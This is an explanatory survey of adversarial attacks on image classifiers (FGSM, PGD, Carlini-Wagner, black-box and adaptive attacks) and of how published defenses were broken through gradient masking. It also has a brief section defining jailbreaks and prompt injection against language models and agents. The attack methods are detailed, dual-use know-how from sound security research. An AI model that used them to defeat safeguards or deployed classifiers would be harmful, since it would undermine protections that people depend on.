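# Adversarial defenses for image classifiers, and attacks on large language models

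## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model makes an error. Most research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. The change to the picture is often too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading neural network of the time, labelled correctly, and altered the pixels imperceptibly. In one set of pictures they published, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

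Researchers have since proposed a long line of defenses, and other researchers have broken many of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the literature at more than 3,000 papers when they introduced *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Much of the effort has now moved to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, where the input is a message or a document. But the basic ideas come from work on images and are easiest to see there.

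### Pixels, scores and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. For convenience, each number is scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store 256 levels for each number, so the smallest possible step is 1/255.

The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network's answer is the label with the highest probability. Papers in this field often use three test sets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 grey pixels each), CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

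The loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network is, where θ stands for the network's weights, x for the input and y for the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss.

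An attacker uses the same gradient method as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each of the input's 150,528 numbers, and a positive entry means that raising that number raises the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes all the entries in one backward pass.

### What the attacker may do

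An attack result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls these the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack, which is usually harder). The attacker's access to the model ranges from full access to its weights (a white-box attack) to only sending inputs and seeing outputs (a black-box attack). Evaluators mostly prefer to assume white-box access because it gives the worst case.

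For images, the attacker's capability is defined by a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the size of the change. The changes it allows depend on how size is measured. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the picture. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every number by up to 8 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one of them by half the brightness range, or all of them by about 0.009 of the range, a little over two levels. Croce and colleagues use these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and a tighter ℓ∞ budget, 4/255, for ImageNet. The budget is meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

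Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither distance accurately matches human vision. A budget that is too large can also make a result meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cite an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a figure like that mainly shows that the attack used in the test was weak.

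Three measurements follow from the threat model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack achieves its goal, and it should also be reported with the budget. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, count an attack as successful regardless of the size of the change, and report the average size separately.

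### From spam filters to photographs

Adversarial examples were studied before they had that name. Biggio and Roli trace the problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that added up a weight for each word in a message. A few well-chosen edits got a message past these filters while leaving it readable. Spammers were doing the same by hand, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words common in legitimate mail.

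These filters were linear, so researchers could still hope that more complex models would hold up better. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted in 2017) tested this on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier that can be linear or nonlinear, and on small neural networks. The attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score from "malicious" toward "legitimate". If a step went past the permitted distance, the attack moved the point back to that limit. The main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in the file's structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past the linear detector.

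In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in deep networks for object recognition, with changes too small for people to see. They looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l at x + r, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. They report that the method worked on every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied.

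### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how invisible changes can have a large effect. Let its score be the sum of each input multiplied by its weight, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. If the attacker changes each input i by δᵢ, the score changes by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every input by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the products then have the same sign, so the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

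With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 47. Softmax turns a lead of just 5 between two labels into odds of roughly 150 to 1, so 47 is overwhelming. If each input moves by the same 8/255 but the signs are random, the products mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here it is about 0.12, almost 400 times smaller.

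Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued more generally that if the largest change to any pixel is held fixed, the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. They trained a plain linear model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on digits altered by up to 0.25 per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues' experiments also show that random noise is much less effective. Gaussian noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large left none.

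The best attack depends on how the budget limits changes. The PDF attacker's budget capped the total number of added keywords but set no small limit on each one. Against a linear detector, the best plan was therefore to add the keyword with the heaviest weight until its count reached the allowed maximum, then move on to the next heaviest. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is better to make a tiny change to every input feature.

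Researchers dispute whether this account explains the errors of deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that common network designs behave linearly enough for it to apply, because designers choose components that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly on networks made up of linear pieces. If the proposal were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the adversarial direction crossed markedly more boundaries between pieces than a random direction did. However, Carlini and Wagner had found that the logit of the target label rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible, since a path can have many small bends and still climb steadily. The network is probably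 not literally linear near an image, but the combined effect of many small, coordinated changes still helps explain why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable.

### One step, then many

The quickest attack treats the loss as if it were linear around the image. The gradient then plays the part of the weights, and the argument above gives the best change directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

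The fast gradient sign method, named by Goodfellow and colleagues, changes each pixel by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss, and it requires computing only one gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack caused a more capable nonlinear network to misclassify 89.4% of the images, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

A single-step attack uses only the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient changes along the way. The resulting error matters when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner tested the single-step method on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The method produced a wrong label every time, with an average change of only 0.004 per input. When they chose the target label at random, it succeeded on 2% of images, while an iterative version that took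 many small steps succeeded on 99%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard form of that many-step idea. Mądry and colleagues write one step of it as follows:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps. The gradient is taken afresh at xₜ, so the direction follows the bends in the loss. The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection: if the step has left the permitted region, the procedure moves the image to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget this is just clipping, since any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any that has fallen below 0 or risen above 1 returns to the valid range. For an ℓ2 budget the procedure shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the attacker is descending on the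 negative of the loss. For a targeted attack one steps downhill on the loss for the desired label.)

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2 levels each during training and 20 such steps in their hardest test. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 levels without that limit, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed region and keep moving along it. They also started each run from a random point within the budget, because a search that only climbs can get stuck at a local maximum.

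To test how much the starting point matters, Madry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different altered images, but the final losses were very close, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist where gradients do not lead, and the conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had found a case where gradients were uninformative. Their small neural networks had regions where the score was almost flat, and the plain gradient attack stalled there, which made the networks look much more secure than they were. The attack worked when the researchers added a term that pulled the search toward known legitimate files.

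### The Carlini-Wagner objective

PGD fixes a budget and asks whether an error exists inside it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, published a year earlier, asks how close the nearest error is. Given an image x and a target label t, it looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 size of the change. The second is a penalty for not yet having reached the target, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The penalty is

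f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i. Inside is the lead of the strongest rival over the target, which is positive while some other label is winning and negative once t has won. With κ = 0 the penalty vanishes at the moment the target label takes the lead. From there, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, the search works only on bringing the altered image closer to the original. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero and would go on pulling toward ever greater confidence. An attacker who does want a confident error, for example to improve the odds of fooling another model as well, sets κ above zero.

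Carlini and Wagner reached this formula by comparing seven candidate penalties. The best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual choice until then. Cross-entropy did poorly because of softmax. When a network is almost certain of its answer, softmax makes the probability of the target label barely respond to small changes in the image, so the slope is close to zero. Near the original images they measured an average slope of about one millionth, compared with one half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large for the rest of it. Logits do not flatten out in this way, so a single c can work throughout the search.

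The attack finds c with 20 rounds of binary search, each running up to 10,000 optimization steps. It keeps pixel values valid by writing each one in terms of tanh, a function whose output stays within a fixed range. It then rounds the result to real brightness levels, which matters when the changes are this small. On Inception v3, the ℓ2 attack produced a randomly chosen target label for all 1,000 test images, with an average distance of 0.96. That network takes 268,203 input numbers, so the root-mean-square change is about half a brightness level per number. A version for the ℓ∞ distance could produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

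Carlini has since described nearly all such attacks as two decisions, what quantity to optimize and which optimizer to use. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he recalled that Mądry's group kept a good objective and a similar optimizer but confined the image to a small region around the original. After years of breaking defenses, he advises starting with the simplest objective because it is the easiest to debug when the search fails. This matters for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs around a particular defense.

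### Attacks without the weights

The methods so far need the gradient, and therefore the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can use transfer, which means training or downloading a substitute model, using full access to it to make adversarial images, and sending them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that some adversarial examples also fooled networks with different designs or training data. In a test of two similar digit classifiers, examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one in 20.3% of cases, and examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one in 6.6%. Larger random noise fooled neither.

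An attacker can improve a substitute model by labeling its training data with the target's outputs. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes for their PDF detectors on only 100 files, each labeled by the real detector. Attacks made with these substitutes were only slightly less likely to evade detection than attacks made with full knowledge of the detector.

The other way is to attack through repeated queries alone. If the system reports probabilities, the attacker can alter the image slightly, query again and see whether the probability of the correct label fell. Enough comparisons give an estimate of the gradient. Testing each pixel's color values one at a time would take over 150,000 queries for a single gradient of a 224-by-224 color image, so practical methods change many values at once or try random alterations and keep those that help. If the system reports only a label, the attacker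 can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it step by step toward the image they want misclassified, checking that the label stays wrong. Biggio and Roli caution that the term "black-box" exaggerates the attacker's ignorance. For example, someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and its training data were pictures of animals.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attack matters. They had already hardened the network by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples generated against it during training. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 throughout.

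| Attack | What the attacker has | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.3% |
| Gradient sign method | The weights | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD | The weights | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD | The weights | 20 | 45.8% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | The weights | 30 | 46.8% |
| PGD, transferred | A separately trained copy | 7 | 64.2% |
| PGD, transferred | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 7 | 86.0% |

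An evaluator who tried only the last attack would conclude that the network had lost almost no accuracy, but an attack that uses the weights and takes twenty steps cuts its accuracy by nearly half. Query attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues found that a ranking based on a strong label-only attack still tended to overstate robustness, even compared with the figures published by the defenses' inventors.

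### The vocabulary for language models

In the same Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini treats as a separate category attacks in which a person types messages to a language model and tries to talk it into misbehaving. Text has no natural equivalent of changing a pixel by 8/255, and the goals also differ, so the field uses additional terms. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a language model to produce what its developer forbids. Prompt injection is text or other content from a third party, such as a web page or an incoming email, that makes a language model act against its user's intent. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, email or a file system.

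### Three grounds for trusting a defense

The most common reason to trust a defense, for images or text, is that it has survived strong attacks. An attack can prove that an error exists by finding one, but its failure doesn't prove that there are none, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues try to tighten this bound by running four different attacks in sequence, each on the images that withstood the previous ones. Three of the attacks use gradients and one uses only queries. Even when the measured accuracy is correct, an attacker can try more than once. Carlini remarks that an attacker facing a defense with 70% accuracy under attack should try about four times. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the four succeeds in 76% of cases.

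A defense can also rely on a proof. For a given image, it may be possible to show mathematically that no change within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the prediction. The share of test images with such a guarantee at the chosen budget is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it holds against any future attack within that budget. Computing the exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer, and computable bounds often fall well below the true value, especially if the network was trained without regard to the proof.

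Or the model's failure may do little damage. This ground depends on the system around the model, and it can hold when the other two do not. A malicious web page may fool an agent completely but achieve very little if the agent has no passwords and cannot send anything without its user's approval.

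## Why have so many published defenses for image classifiers been broken?

Most of the defenses that researchers have broken made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They usually did this through gradient masking, in which part of the defense makes the gradient useless to the attacker. A standard attack such as PGD then stalls, and the network looks robust. But someone who knows how the defense works can design an adaptive attack that gets around the masking. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2016. Several teams tested many defenses at once, so there are counts of how many broke as well as individual cases.

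### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training two networks in succession. The first divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The second trains at the same temperature, but learns from the first network's probabilities instead of plain labels. T returns to 1 when the second network is put into use. On one of the networks they studied, this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. They attributed the gain to a 10³⁰-fold reduction in the gradients that the attack relied on.

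Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt the defense on MNIST with a temperature of T = 100 and measured the logits. Because training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The sum of their absolute values rose from an average of 5.8 to 482. When T is set back to 1 at test time, logits that large saturate the softmax, and the gradient vanishes. An attacker could use the gradients of the logits instead, but the existing attack then weighted every change in a logit equally, even changes that did not affect the answer.

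Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T once more before computing the gradient. They also made two smaller changes to how it chose pixels. The original attack had produced a chosen wrong label for 0.45% of images on the distilled network. The repaired version did so for 96.4%, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although they warn that they had tuned it for the distilled one. The stronger attacks they published the next month succeeded every time on both kinds of network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposed an improved version of the defense, conceded that attackers could evade the original defense.

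### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving hard, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the approach. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attack that was not designed to evade the detector. Against attacks built for each detector, five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

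Two of the methods trained a network to recognize adversarial examples. One added an "adversarial" label to the classifier, and the other used a separate yes-or-no network. On MNIST they caught 98.5% and 98% of the examples from an attack that was not designed to evade them. To beat the separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one function that had an extra label. The function chose that label whenever the detector's score was positive, so an ordinary targeted attack on it had to fool both the classifier and the detector. The attack always succeeded, and the average ℓ2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. For the detector with the built-in extra label, the size rose to 2.26.

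The detectors had learned to recognize the output of particular attacks, but an attacker could produce something else. Carlini and Wagner also warned against testing only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, these two detectors wrongly flagged 40% of normal images when set to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacks were not designed to evade them.

### Hidden gradients and how attackers recover them

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defense's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the six was a detection method whose creators said they had not intended it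 as a defense. The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either defense below what its paper claimed.

Some defenses process the image before classification using a step that has no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defense to get the network's output, but replaces the step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step returns an image close to its input, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. The substitution makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out.

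Thermometer encoding, another of the nine, needed a more specific replacement. It turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 became 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Using the ramp on the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker, because it was then attacking a different network.

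Other defenses add randomness. Each run gives a different gradient, and a step that fools one random version may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradients from many runs:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random transformation, E is the average over its possible values, and t₁ to tₙ are n random draws. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, had been tested only with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step and corrected a numerical fault reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another team, whose defense resized and padded each image at random, had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT defeated that defense too, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier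 got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

A gradient can also shrink to nothing or grow out of control when a defense repeats a computation many times, since backpropagation multiplies the effects of all the repetitions. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce and classifies that image. An attacker can avoid this problem by changing what to search over. Athalye and colleagues searched only images the generator could produce and found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The actual defense reproduced images imperfectly, so many of these examples stopped working. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of digits, which made Defense-GAN the defense they broke only partly.

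| Defense | What blocks the gradient | Remedy | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Pixels become on-off codes | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Random, non-differentiable image processing | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long chain of generative steps | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

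Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget, about 20 points higher than with the encoding. The network with the encoding was trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a stronger one.

### Warning signs and good practice

A tester can often spot gradient masking before anyone has built a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues list several signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the weights beats one with access, or random sampling within the perturbation budget finds errors that a gradient attack misses. Another sign is that the attack's success rate doesn't rise as the budget grows, or stays below 100% when there is no limit, even though the attacker can then replace the whole image.

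The published results for thermometer encoding already contained one of these signs. Its designers reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another network. More recently, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied the test with an unlimited budget to classifiers for images of ballots. On one network, an iterative attack left 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel by the full range. Masking affected every iterative attack that used cross-entropy on that network.

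Athalye and colleagues also advise designers on how to test their defenses. Designers should state the threat model and make a specific claim, such as a robust accuracy at a given budget against an attacker who has the weights. They should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time, because a defense that makes each attack ten times slower is no more robust. They should publish the code and the trained model. They should count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack in the test. They should run the final adaptive attack after completing the defense, and run a new one after any later change to the defense.

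### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

This advice had an effect, and the share of defense papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They examined thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and got around all of them. Almost all of these papers had included adaptive attacks, but the designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out what had to change for the new one.

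The k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defense deliberately breaks gradients. Each layer of an ordinary network passes on its positive values and sets the negative ones to zero. In k-WTA, each layer keeps only its k largest values, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, making the network's output jump. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% robust accuracy with normal training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

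Tramèr and colleagues first noticed that the original attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. The only black-box test transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained copy, which is often a weak attack, and no test searched for them by querying the defended network directly. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss swung wildly and adversarial examples turned up apparently by chance. They then measured the network's output along a random direction from a clean image. It stayed flat for a stretch, jumped, and stayed flat again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient was correct on each flat stretch but gave no information about the jumps.

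The final attack therefore sampled a wider area around each image. At each step, it estimated the average slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with noise about as large as the budget. Averaging smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall trend. After 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Like thermometer encoding, k-WTA had undone the benefit of adversarial training.

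Another of the thirteen defenses failed because of its arithmetic. It combined several networks so that their outputs formed an error-correcting code. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn any picture grey. They took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code used a chain of exponentials and logarithms that mostly canceled out on paper but was numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary steps and changing the loss brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five restarts per label, brought it below 5%.

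Averaging over a defense's randomness can fail if the attacker optimizes the wrong quantity, as happened with a detector called The Odds are Odd. It added noise to an image and rejected the image if the logits shifted too much. Its designers had tested it against PGD with EOT, which averages over the noise, but PGD pushes for high confidence, and the detector flagged abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the altered image's logits match those of a normal image from another class. The detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these images in one version and 10% in another. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them, even though it rejects some normal images by mistake.

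Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses using only known tools, and tried to stay close to plain gradient descent with a well-chosen loss. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses.

### AutoAttack

A few weeks later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automatic test that anyone could run. It runs four attacks in sequence and has no settings for the user to choose. Croce and Hein meant it as a minimum test for any new defense, and RobustBench later adopted it.

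The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found. It uses the cross-entropy loss, so it can still stall on a network with inflated logits, such as one trained with defensive distillation.

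The second attack keeps the same search but changes the loss. The difference of logits ratio, in its basic form, is

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the logit of the correct label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The top line is the correct label's lead over its best rival, as in the Carlini-Wagner loss. Because of the division, multiplying all the logits by 100 changes nothing, so a defense cannot hide the gradient by inflating them. AutoAttack uses a targeted version and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.

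The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes its label, treating the boundary between labels as flat at each step. It also targets nine labels. The fourth, the Square Attack, is a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries. It doesn't use gradients, so it can work when a defense has blocked them.

Using a variety of attacks matters because each one sometimes fails badly. On one network from Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the attack with the new loss reduced it to zero. Against the k-WTA defense, FAB found no adversarial examples, while the Square Attack alone cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

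Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, and all but one were less accurate than their designers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. They also used EOT to test nine networks with random components, and all nine were less accurate than reported. By contrast, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network dropped only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

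Some networks had almost no robustness left. On a RobustBench table from late 2020, which used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, four defenses scored below 2%:

| Defense | Where it appeared | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Regularization | Preprint, 2020 | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the Hidden Space | ICCV 2019 | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | ICLR 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
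| ClusTR | Preprint, 2020 | 91.03% | 0.00% |

An undefended network in the same table also scored 0.00%. The ICCV paper had reported 32.32% and the ICLR paper 15.5%. Croce and Hein's self-adjusting PGD with plain cross-entropy had already lowered those scores to 8.16% and 2.06%, so breaking these defenses did not require an unusual attack.

### Breaks since 2023

Defenses accepted at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, have also been broken. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) found that AI-Guardian, which appeared there in 2023, was no more robust than an undefended network. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction. SABRE, accepted in 2024, appeared strong because of a bug in its evaluation code. Carlini corrected one line, and SABRE's accuracy fell to 0% (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024). The designers added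 a component, which contained another bug, and changing one more line brought accuracy below the baseline. They revised the defense two more times. Carlini broke one revision by disabling a single line during the attack and the other by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

Attackers make mistakes of this kind too. A defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines a network's internal layers over several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions. A bug in the first reported break made the changes to the image ten times larger than the budget allowed. The corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), still found severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive techniques cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

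Defenses based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are harder to evaluate. The best known, DiffPure, adds some noise to the incoming picture to try to mask the attacker's changes, then has the model remove the noise before classification. Its designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with estimated gradients, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). But the process is both random and very deep, so it combines two of the obstacles that Athalye and colleagues described. Estimating gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged also works poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared purifiers on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression leave a picture mostly unchanged, whereas diffusion alters its structure.

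Successful attacks therefore compute the gradient through the entire chain of denoising steps, one segment at a time to save memory. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, concludes that such attacks can break these defenses, and *FlowPure* (2025) says that researchers have frequently overestimated their robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a limited test of one attack on a weak purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack took two days on two A100 processors and reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images that had been classified correctly. The purifier sometimes caused errors even without an attack, so its figures are hard to compare with those for other defenses. This is good evidence that the early claims were too high, but much weaker evidence about how much protection a stronger purifier keeps.

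*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression on 60 web pages as a defense for agents that read pages as images. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defense and 8.3% against one who did. Adding noise to the page instead gave 39.6% and 12.1%. With only 60 pages, the margins of error are wide, but they are far too small to account for either drop. Athalye and colleagues had already beaten JPEG compression eight years earlier by treating it as if it did nothing.

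### Why the claims were wrong

Weak testing by the designers explains most of these cases. They ran attacks for too few steps, used a loss that their own defense had disabled, or tried several nearly identical attacks. In one of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues studied, three of the attacks were close variants of PGD, and each ran for only ten steps. The strongest evidence is that the attackers had to invent little. AutoAttack exposed large overestimates of robustness using the same settings for every defense, and correcting one line of code was enough to break SABRE. Testing one's own defense is also harder than attacking someone else's, because the designer has to rule out every attack, while the attacker needs to find only one that works.

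Publication incentives probably contributed, though the evidence is circumstantial. Reviewers at leading conferences accepted the nine ICLR defenses, the thirteen later ones, AI-Guardian and SABRE, so peer review did not reliably catch weak tests. This record is what we would expect from a field that rewards high robustness figures without requiring an outside attack, but also from honest mistakes on a hard problem. The designers' behavior suggests mistakes more than deliberate exaggeration. All thirteen teams whose work Tramèr and colleagues examined shared their code, and twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, while the other did not reply.

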